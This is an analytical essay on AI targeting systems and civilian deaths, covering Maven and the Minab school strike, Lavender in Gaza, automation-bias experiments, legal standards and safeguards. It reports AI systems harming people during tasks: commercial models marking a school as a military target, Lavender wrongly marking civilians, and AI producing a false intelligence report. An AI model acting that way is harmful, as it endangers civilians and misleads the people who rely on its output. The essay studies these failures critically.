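The reviewers had little time. If staff had reviewed 1,000 targets one at a time, day and night for three days, each would have received just over four minutes. Teams worked in parallel, so the real figure was higher, but staff once studied planned strikes on fixed buildings like this one for weeks. The size of the campaign also makes rare errors likely. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. If one record in a thousand were wrong in this way, 13 of those strikes would have hit the wrong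 kind of place.

### What Maven did at Minab

People had labelled the school a military building years before the strike, and no published account describes a classifier doing so. Maven helped to combine intelligence and prioritise targets. According to Hindustan Times, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no such warning.

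Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Nothing published contradicts the second claim. Maven could hardly have flagged the analyst's 2019 note if it had no access to the tool that held it. It could presumably have flagged the age of the record or the image if anyone had built that function. After the attack, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it.

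So the staff expected a check that Palantir says was never part of its job. Who was responsible for the missing check depends on what Palantir had told its users and what the contract required, and neither is public. Either way, the reliance on Maven explains how the error went undetected until the strike, but not how it arose.

Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. They told him that the compound had probably been on a target list for a long time and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have prevented it, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Retired general Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, also faulted the humans and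 told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The sources were probably right about the origin of the error. But Albergotti was writing less than three weeks after the strike, and according to later leaks from the inquiry, over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, alongside faulty intelligence and old imagery. Even if people made the error, the software may have contributed to it, since staff may have checked less because they thought Maven was checking.

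A later study provides evidence against the claim that AI would have noticed the school. The research institute Vals AI showed current commercial models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025, including one with children on a playground, and asked the models to mark or list military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report on the study, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building as a military target in 69% of ordinary tests. Results varied a good deal between developers.

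These were general-purpose models, not the algorithms in Maven, and asking a model for targets may make it more likely to report some. A model asked whether the picture contained a school might have done much better. But the planners were looking for targets too, and their images were reportedly older. The test makes it doubtful that software would have caught the mistake from the pictures alone. It has no bearing on the business listing, which any text search could have found.

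### The dead, and the unpublished inquiry

Most accounts agree that the strike killed more than 150 people, the great majority of them children. Bloomberg counts 123 children. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Iranian state media have used a higher figure of 168, as in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

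A UN fact-finding mission examined the strike on the school and a second strike, in Lamerd, that killed 22 people. It reported to the Human Rights Council that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding concerns the attacker's conduct, regardless of the software used.

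Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American, but by mid-October 2026 the administration had still not admitted it. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said then that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, meant to hold back the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the department to hand over the report. Until it appears, the account of Maven's role rests on unnamed officials whose motives are unknown, and blaming a contractor's software could suit some of them.

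### Lavender

The claims about Israel's Lavender system come closest to describing a classifier that labelled civilians as combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on features that known members shared.

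According to these sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use and no longer required officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

An accuracy of 90% means that one in ten of the people marked was marked wrongly, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000. With a sample of 300, the number could be between about 2,500 and 5,000 from the margin of error alone. The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold used at the time of the test, and the sources said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set that threshold.

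Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks for one person. Because the officers assumed that the armed groups had no women in such roles, this check would catch a woman whom the system had marked, but it would miss a civilian man.

The sources described mistakes of more than one kind. Some were classification errors that came from the labels in the training data. A person who had worked with the data scientists said that the data scientists included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in that data, and that this made the system more likely to pick out civilians such as police and civil-defence workers. Other mistakes were errors in data association, in which the wrong person was identified, such as a man with the same name and nickname as a militant, or one who had been given a militant's old phone.

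A perfect classifier would not have spared most of the civilians who died in such strikes, because the army had not mistaken the wives and children in those houses for fighters. The sources said that the army preferred to bomb men marked as targets while they were at home, and that early in the war it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a single junior militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It said that the system the journalists described was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal requirements.

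Later evidence makes the first part of the denial hard to accept as it stands. The Guardian published a video of a February 2023 talk in which a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described how his staff start from known members of an armed group, rank other people by their resemblance to them and set a threshold. He said they had used this method in Gaza in 2021, but that people made the decisions. The talk predates the war, so it does not confirm the 90% or 20-second figures, which still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts.

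In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of militants. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Those figures would mean that about 17% of the dead were fighters. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they do not measure how often Lavender was wrong, because they cover deaths from every kind of attack.

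### Why so few errors can be traced to a classifier

Public evidence does not show that any death in the American cases resulted from a classifier mistaking a civilian for a combatant. People have testified that such errors were common with Lavender, but no one whom the system wrongly marked and a strike then killed has been publicly named.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason so little is known about these strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to study enough cases to establish the effect on civilians. Maven's role at Barisha became public only after about six and a half years. A reviewer who doesn't know that software first flagged a van will attribute the mistake to whoever fired.

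Whether software or a person misclassifies a civilian depends partly on how they divide the work. If software only detects a van and people misjudge who is in it, the error is theirs, even though they might never have looked at the van without the software. Systems that score people by their behaviour, as Lavender reportedly did, are more likely to make the error themselves, because they estimate whether someone belongs to an armed group.

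A wrong classification can also keep a civilian death out of the records, because the military will probably list the dead man as a fighter, as it did after human misidentifications in Iraq and Syria. Someone then has to prove that he was a civilian and, separately, find out what the software had shown.

AI can also mislead a military when no classifier is involved. During the war with Iran, the US military began making plans in response to a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and staff had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Unnamed sources made the near miss public months later.

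Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used against Iran had largely performed their tasks as programmed. That may well be true, and it is consistent with Barisha and Minab, where people died but no one has shown that the software malfunctioned. However, the strikes, the software's output and most of the reviews are secret, so the public record would look much the same if classifier errors were common. The lack of confirmed errors is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

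## How do automated errors differ from ordinary human misjudgement?

The public record contains too few confirmed cases to show whether people or software misidentify civilians more often. Comparing how each goes wrong is easier. The comparison depends on the software, because a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, as Wood and colleagues argue. An image classifier is the closest match for an analyst watching drone video, because both work from the same pictures.

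### Does one fault repeat in every strike?

A classifier that mistakes a water tank on a cart for a mortar will do so on every system that runs the same version. An analyst who tends to make the same mistake affects only the feeds he watches, and a colleague may notice the error.

Automated and human errors differ less than they seem to, because analysts' errors are correlated too. Analysts take the same courses, learn the same descriptions of a car bomb and read the same threat reports. At the cotton gin in 2016, at Barisha in 2019 and in Kabul in 2021, different people took an apparent second blast as a sign that the strike had hit explosives or weapons.

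Suppose each of two reviewers misidentifies a share *p* of the civilians they see. The correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both reviewers misidentify the same civilian is:

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer has a 10% chance of misclassifying a civilian as a combatant, the chance that both do so is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they are two copies of one program. For two analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), it is 3.7%. A second analyst is therefore a better check than a second copy of the software, but a much weaker one than a fully independent reviewer. A classifier trained on the analysts' own labels is also a poor check on them.

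Software is easier to correct than human judgement. Developers can fix a fault once and send the new version to every unit overnight, although a bad update spreads just as fast. Analysts have to be taught individually, and the lesson about second blasts evidently did not reach enough of them.

### Volume and speed

Suppose an analyst checks 20 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly flags 2% of them, while a program checks 20,000 an hour and wrongly flags 0.2%. The program's error rate is a tenth of the analyst's, but it produces 40 false positives an hour, while the analyst produces one every two and a half hours.

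Whether those 40 alerts lead to deaths depends on what limits the number of strikes. If aircraft are scarce, commanders can choose the best-supported targets, and a more accurate program should reduce the number of mistakes. If targets are scarce, more alerts may lead to more strikes. In Somalia, the number of strikes grew much faster than the number of deaths per strike after Maven arrived, though the rules for strikes had also changed.

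Speed also reduces the number of people who might object. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that twenty people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those staff would never have looked closely at a target, but some would have and might have objected.

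### A child's gait, a water shortage and Ramadan

People know many things about the world that nobody has to enter in a database. An analyst can recognise a child by the way a small figure runs. An analyst who knows that a district has no running water will expect to see men loading heavy containers, and one who knows it is Ramadan will expect families to be indoors during the day and the shops to be full at other times.

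People who have this knowledge do not always use it. Analysts in Kabul mistook water containers for explosives. The coalition must also have known that it was Ramadan when it attacked the motorcyclist near Mosul University.

Software can use some of the same context if somebody supplies it. Developers could train a network to recognise how children move, with enough labelled video of children filmed from above. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, warns that engineers who spend most of their time labelling military targets and little time labelling protected objects will build systems that neglect civilians. Developers can easily add a calendar to a program, but a water shortage that began yesterday is harder to add because somebody has to realise that it matters. An analyst who hears about the shortage can take it into account when he sees the next car.

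Software can also rely on context that nobody intended it to use. Devitt describes a model that learned to predict serious covid from whether patients were lying down for their scans, because the sicker ones usually were. Analysts make a similar mistake when they treat everyone near a suspected headquarters as suspicious, but they can explain their reasoning if asked.

### Expressing doubt

An analyst can say why he is unsure, for example because trees hide half the courtyard. That explanation is more useful than a classifier's confidence score of 70%, since it suggests moving the drone. A standard classifier also has no way to indicate that the right class is missing from its list.

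An analyst's doubt often doesn't reach the person who decides. When an analyst types "two adult men" into a chat, the officer who reads it cannot tell how clear the view was. A classifier's confidence score, by contrast, can reach the officer unchanged if the designers choose to display it.

Software and people can both be overconfident. Testers can detect this in software, such as the U.S. Air Force's experimental targeting program, by comparing its confidence scores with how often it was right. The same test would work on people. A commander could ask analysts to attach a percentage to every identification and later check how often the 90% judgements were right, though nothing in the published accounts of Raqqa or Kabul suggests that anyone did.

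### Fatigue and fear

Steady attention is probably the best-supported advantage of software, as Maven's detection of the person in the bushes in Somalia suggests.

The crews of the Patriot battery in Kuwait and of the USS Vincennes thought they were about to die, and fear probably affected what they saw. Most of the analysts in the air war against ISIS were far from the target and in no danger, but they could still fear for others, as the strike cell in Kabul probably did after the airport bombing.

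Software doesn't feel fear, but a frightened commander can change its settings. If he lowers the alert threshold from 90% to 70% after an attack on his troops, the classifier will flag more civilians, and will do so consistently, day and night.

### Replaying the mistake

If developers have kept the video and the exact version of the software, they can run a classifier again on the same frames and get the same answer. They can then erase the white bags from the picture and see whether the score for "explosives factory" falls. They cannot test an analyst this way, because the analyst now knows that the people in the yard were civilians.

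Measuring an error rate is harder than replaying one error because it requires knowing who the people in the images really were. Hathaway and Khan recount that American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019. Central Command later said the strikes had killed sixteen fighters and four civilians. It did not class another sixty of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS territory sometimes took up arms. If some of those sixty were civilians, the official record would be the wrong standard for testing a classifier.

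Measuring the error rate reliably also takes many cases. If a program makes no mistakes on *n* civilians, the 95% upper confidence limit for its true error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it misidentifies fewer than one civilian in 1,000 therefore requires testing it on around 3,000 confirmed civilians without a mistake.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Devitt's chapter cites the work of Lawrence Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, for the more modest view that people and AI working together could protect civilians better if the military does it well.

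Speed could also save lives. In her earlier work on autonomous weapons, Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after a missile launch. A person can do little in the last few seconds, but a weapon that recognised the child might abort or hit a different corner of the building. The example is important because Khan found that people often entered the target area after weapon release. The software's task is also relatively simple, since it only has to detect a person, not decide whether he is a fighter.

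Devitt also cites two critics of autonomous weapons, Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, who argue that these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires, such as weighing military necessity against harm to civilians, or adapt when something morally relevant changes. This objection is strongest when the task is to judge whether a person is a civilian or a combatant, and much weaker against a program that only warns an officer that somebody has walked into view.

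There is little direct evidence comparing human and automated errors. In the reported tests of Maven, soldiers identified tanks more often than the software did, but those tests date from 2024 or earlier and concerned finding targets, not sparing civilians. No published test appears to have had trained analysts and a current classifier judge the same video of people whose true status was known. Software will probably make fewer mistakes than humans in narrow tasks with plenty of reliable examples, such as finding people in a frame. No public evidence supports the claim that it would be better at telling a fighter from a farmer.

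### When a person approves a machine's mistake

In a decision-support system, software makes a mistake and a person approves it. Two things weaken this approval, which people often describe as a safeguard.

One reason a human reviewer can miss a classifier's errors is that he usually looks at the same picture. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 civilians as fighters. An analyst might clear 80 out of 100 ordinary civilians. But the flagged civilians looked like fighters to the software, perhaps because each was carrying something long, so he might clear only 50 of them.

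Automation bias can also keep civilians on a target list. Suppose software wrongly lists 100 civilians as combatants, and an analyst using his own judgement would clear 50 of them. If he accepts the software's classification in a third of those 50 cases, he clears only about 33, and about 67 civilians stay on the list. Training him to be more sceptical could at best bring that number back down to 50. Reducing it further would take different evidence, such as a second camera or somebody who knows the village.

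Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike made an error of omission.

Following a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, saying that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that identification. This overstates the case somewhat, because the code the computer recorded did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. It is more accurate to say that the crew overlooked the computer's data than that they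 distrusted it.

Staff may also approve a machine's mistakes because they are ordered to trust it. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault then lies with senior commanders. They apply this to Israel's Lavender system. Citing a Washington Post report, they think it likely that early accounts of officers having only seconds per target were wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said they did have only seconds. In both accounts, commanders decided how much error to tolerate.

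### Aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

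In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice that was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could then change their answer, and did in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so they changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements.

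People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow the algorithm. Their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The differences are fairly small, and probably few people were at the top of the scale for AI background, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

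The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not in itself an error. The survey mainly measures how easily advice changes people's minds. People who did well in practice were less likely to be swayed. Those with no correct practice answers changed their minds on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect score.

### A robot that guesses

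Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a more alarming result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The researchers told participants that they were directing an armed drone and showed them pictures of the devastation from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

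A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually processed nothing and disagreed half the time, whether or not they were right. Participants could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire, and nobody told them whether they had been correct.

| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
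|---|---|---|
| Number | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. When online participants disagreed with the robot, they deferred to it 65% of the time if it was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and 68% of the time if it was a lifelike humanoid.

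The effect on confidence may matter even more for real strikes. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In the laboratory, those who changed their decision about whether to kill after the robot disagreed were no more confident afterwards (48%) than before (49%).

There was some sign of caution. In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

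Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and by the standard of the robot's real accuracy it was. But participants could not know that the robot was guessing. Suppose someone who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the person is right are:

$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.20}{0.28 \times 0.80} \approx 0.64$$

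That is a probability of 39%, so changing the answer would be sensible. The participants' mistake was assuming that an untested machine was competent. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

### Students, cadets and crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public was a fair substitute for the military, because junior personnel would do this kind of work and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. In a new study, Kahn and colleagues found reason to expect a difference. They ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey.

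In the rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including those where the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the public still followed wrong advice about twice as often.

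Both groups reportedly showed much more algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easy rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant, but they analysed 516 rounds, nearly as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice. There would have been about 524 of those, since 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine. The analysis may therefore include rounds in which the algorithm confirmed a cadet's answer and the cadet was counted as averse for keeping it. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

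The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. A difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for this, but the model cannot show that West Point's training caused it. The cadets were also not experienced crews. Their average age was under 23, and they volunteered for a small bonus in a course.

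The closest match to real targeting is a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with it. They found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. The effect of aversion on civilians depends on what the system recommends. An officer who distrusts it may refuse to attack a family wrongly identified as combatants, or may ignore a warning that a family is there.

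Other work with military participants concerns attitudes more than errors. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studies what shapes service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, so these comments are weak evidence about behaviour.

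These studies suggest that Holbrook's figure of two-thirds is too high for trained personnel doing a familiar task, but they do not establish that automation bias is rare in operations. Participants in the aircraft surveys answered ten questions and received advice that was often wrong. In operations, an officer may see correct recommendations for months before the first bad one, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. The aircraft surveys also gave participants no chance to make the error of omission reported at Minab.

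### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

After Iran shot down Flight PS752 in 2020, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguished between reasonable and unreasonable honest mistakes. A mistake is honest if the attacker sincerely believed that the target was lawful. It is also reasonable if a careful person with the same information and time could have believed it. Someone who had an hour to study a screen but looked at it for only ten seconds may be sincere, but his mistake is unreasonable.

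Whether a mistake was honest matters most for criminal guilt, because someone who sincerely takes a farmer for a fighter does not mean to attack a civilian. Its reasonableness matters more in judging whether the state took the precautions the law requires. In a student thesis, Regojo Montero treats Flight PS752 as a negligent mistake with no possible excuse, and argues that even a reasonable mistake should only reduce the compensation a state owes.

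Software complicates the test of reasonableness. If an officer knows that only 15% of a program's alerts are right, as in the motorcyclist hypothetical, he can hardly claim to believe that a flagged man is a fighter. If tests in the same district show that 95% are right, his belief is much easier to defend. Relying on the alert alone would still be unreasonable if he had a second drone and an hour to check.

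If nobody has measured a system's error rate, whether it is reasonable to trust the system may depend on rank. A lieutenant who has been told that it works, and has no access to its tests, may reasonably believe an alert. The command that issued the system without testing it has no such grounds for trust. Devitt's chapter argues that misinformed people are not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed, but predicts that society will tend to punish the operators and overlook those who built and deployed the system.

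### When does a repeated mistake become a crime?

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined sixteen people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan argue that calling such an event a mistake does not settle whether it was a crime. Several international courts have accepted recklessness as enough for criminal intent, though not consistently. Recklessness means foreseeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which distinguishes it from negligence, the failure to consider the risk at all.

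On this reading, records of past errors are important evidence. Suppose a commander has reports that a classifier regularly marks men carrying irrigation pipes as mortar crews, and he keeps approving strikes on its alerts without further checks. He has foreseen the risk, so the next farmer's death could be a crime even though he hoped the man was a fighter. The same would apply to a commander who knew his analysts kept making that mistake.

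The opposing reading starts from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The article requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person must mean to cause a consequence, such as a death, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, a chamber of the court held that this excludes recklessness. A commander who thinks a particular man is probably a fighter would then lack the necessary intent, even if he knows the software is sometimes wrong. The practical argument for this view is that nearly every attack involves some doubt, and a low threshold could turn ordinary combat decisions into crimes.

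Known error rates make this reading harder to defend. If one alert in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 strikes hits a misidentified civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The commander can sincerely believe that each target is valid and still be practically certain that he will attack civilians over the month. It is unclear whether a court would judge each strike separately or the series as a whole.

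Criminal law that depends on what a person knew, as the recklessness standard does, may also discourage testing. A commander who never measured the error rate can say that he did not foresee the risk, but measuring it would have produced evidence against him.

Hathaway, who wrote the article's section on reform without Khan, argues that prosecuting more individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and that the law should stress the state's obligation to correct systems that produce repeated mistakes. The Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for their rules, and a state can breach this duty even if no individual had criminal intent. The article deliberately leaves AI aside, but a footnote raises the question of whether those who use AI systems must detect and fix the systems' errors.

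If the state has such a duty, its failure to measure an error rate counts against it instead of serving as a defence. A duty on the state suits software errors well, since a faulty classifier may involve a labeller, a contractor, a tester and an officer, none of whom knew enough to be reckless. It also suits the human errors in Iraq and Syria, because the Pentagon had the records to find the patterns and did not look for them. A breach would be hard to prove, because outsiders would need to show that the same error kept happening, and usually only the state has the records they would need.

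## What catches a misreading before a strike, and what does not?

Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian deaths, but the number of incidents kept rising. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) attributes this failure to the military's assumption that civilians died because they were near real targets. In about half of the incidents, the target itself was civilian, and a more precise weapon cannot prevent such deaths.

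Lewis is the former Pentagon adviser whose findings the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut from their 2018 study. He and his colleagues at CNA, a research organisation in Virginia, have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They divide misidentification into two errors: misreading somebody's appearance or behaviour, and "misassociation", which means attaching correct intelligence to the wrong person or place. CNA (2024) lists four broader failures behind the incidents: poor communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce the harm. A check against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

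### Testing, and software that can decline

The earliest check comes before deployment, when developers can test a classifier on images from the place, season and type of camera it will be used with. These tests should reveal many of the errors that distribution shift causes. The U.S. Air Force's experimental targeting program, which was overconfident, shows why the tests are needed.

Test results should list civilians separately, and by type. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 9 of 9,000 civilian cars and 100 of 1,000 tractors. Its overall false positive rate is about 1%, but its rate for tractors is 10%. A commander who knows this can tell staff to ignore its alerts on farmland. Such testing is slow because somebody has to confirm who or what was in the images, and while units wait, they go without software that might have found real launchers. A test done in January also may not be valid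 in July.

Developers can also let a classifier decline to answer and pass unclear objects to an analyst. The relative costs of the possible errors determine when it should do so. Suppose a commander considers a wrong alert 100 times as costly as an extra look by an analyst, and a missed launcher 10 times as costly. If *p* is the probability that an object is a launcher, and the analyst always gets it right, the expected costs are:

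| Software's action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Raises an alert | 100 × (1 − *p*) |
| Dismisses the object | 10 × *p* |
| Asks an analyst | 1 |

Raising an alert has the lowest expected loss only if *p* is above 99%, and dismissing the object only if *p* is below 10%. The software should pass everything in between to an analyst. If it examines 20,000 vehicles an hour and declines to classify 5% of them, analysts will have 1,000 to check every hour. At 20 an hour each, that would take 50 analysts.

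The method works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A farm trailer that scores 99.5% as a rocket launcher, because the list has no class for trailers, would still trigger an alert. A second test can measure how much an image differs from the training data, so that the software declines to classify it if the difference is too great. That would catch some trailers, but the software would also decline more often when the image showed a real launcher under unfamiliar camouflage. No public evidence shows how much either method has reduced errors in real strikes.

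### Where the information came from

After the March 2017 strikes on two supposed ISIS headquarters in Tabqa, reviewers found that the intelligence for each building came from a single, months-old report, according to Khan. The file on one building contained a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that only ISIS used it, and recorded only that an ISIS emir had frequented the site. The military had taken the building off a restricted-targeting list anyway.

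A source record gives the origin and date of every report in a target file. Staff can use it to find old and repeated reports, so they don't need covariance intersection's worst-case assumption about how much the reports overlap. An agency that wants to protect an informant could share a code instead of a name, and software could still recognise that three reports have the same origin.

The Tabqa case suggests that recording the weakness of the evidence is not enough to stop a strike, because that weakness was already on file. A rule requiring a fresh observation before any strike that depends on one old report might help. It would delay some valid strikes and prevent others, since a town may have only one informant.

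No-strike lists can fail even when they are correct. Devitt, Lewis and colleagues describe attacks on listed hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen. Most of the hospital attacks in Yemen occurred during dynamic targeting, when staff have little time to consult a list.

### After a break in observation

If a car disappears under trees, analysts should identify it again before relying on anything they learned earlier. This guards against one form of misassociation, in which a civilian car replaces the original target unnoticed. Lewis and Ilachinski say misassociation often happens because nobody keeps checking that the target is still the same vehicle or group of people.

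In the earlier example, any of 23 similar cars could have been the one that reappeared after a minute, so the odds that it was the original were 1 to 22. Suppose the original had a kind of roof rack found on one car in 100. If the car that reappeared has the same kind, the odds rise to 100 to 22, a probability of about 82%. If analysts were 90% sure that the original carried a bomb, they should now be about 74% sure that this car does. When no such feature is visible, they may have to give up a real target.

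Under American doctrine, staff are expected to identify a target again after losing track of it. This would have made no difference in Kabul, because the analysts never lost Ahmadi's car. They needed to check the first link, between the intelligence and the house.

### What else could it be?

To address confirmation bias, analysts could write down a civilian explanation for each suspicious act and estimate how often civilians do the same thing. In Kabul, they would have had to estimate how many people in the city carry containers of water.

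Lewis and Ilachinski similarly recommend establishing a civilian pattern of life. They found that the American military counts visits to suspected threat locations against a person, but they found no matching process for visits that suggest he is harmless. Software that compared the Corolla's route with a map of aid offices, schools and clinics could have shown the strike cell that the car had spent hours at an aid organisation. This is one of the easiest checks available, as long as the map is current.

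A written explanation has no effect if nobody acts on it. In February 2017 the coalition attacked a hospital in Mosul that it had taken off its no-strike list after concluding that the civilians had left. In the week before the attack, analysts examined still images of children "interacting" with the building. The images were evidence against that conclusion, but the analysts decided that attacking at night would deal with the problem. The attack killed four civilians and injured six.

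Writing explanations takes a few minutes per target, which troops under fire do not have. Analysts could also start entering "farmer" every time out of habit. No published trial appears to have tested the method in real targeting.

### Somebody to argue against the strike

The inspector general's review of the Kabul strike recommended placing someone with the strike team to question its conclusions, a check known as red-teaming, according to Military Times (2021). Of the checks described here, only this one clearly appears in public accounts of the review. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the review's three recommendations as a procedure against confirmation bias, better information sharing, and better assessment of whether civilians are present. The last could include a wider camera view, but the published summaries do not specify one.

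A critic of the drone programme wrote in Just Security that it was hard to imagine why the military had not introduced something as basic as red-teaming long before. Lieutenant General Said, who led the review, limited its recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. That is probably too narrow, because misidentification was just as common among the planned strikes in Khan's sample, and staff planning a strike days ahead have more time to hear objections.

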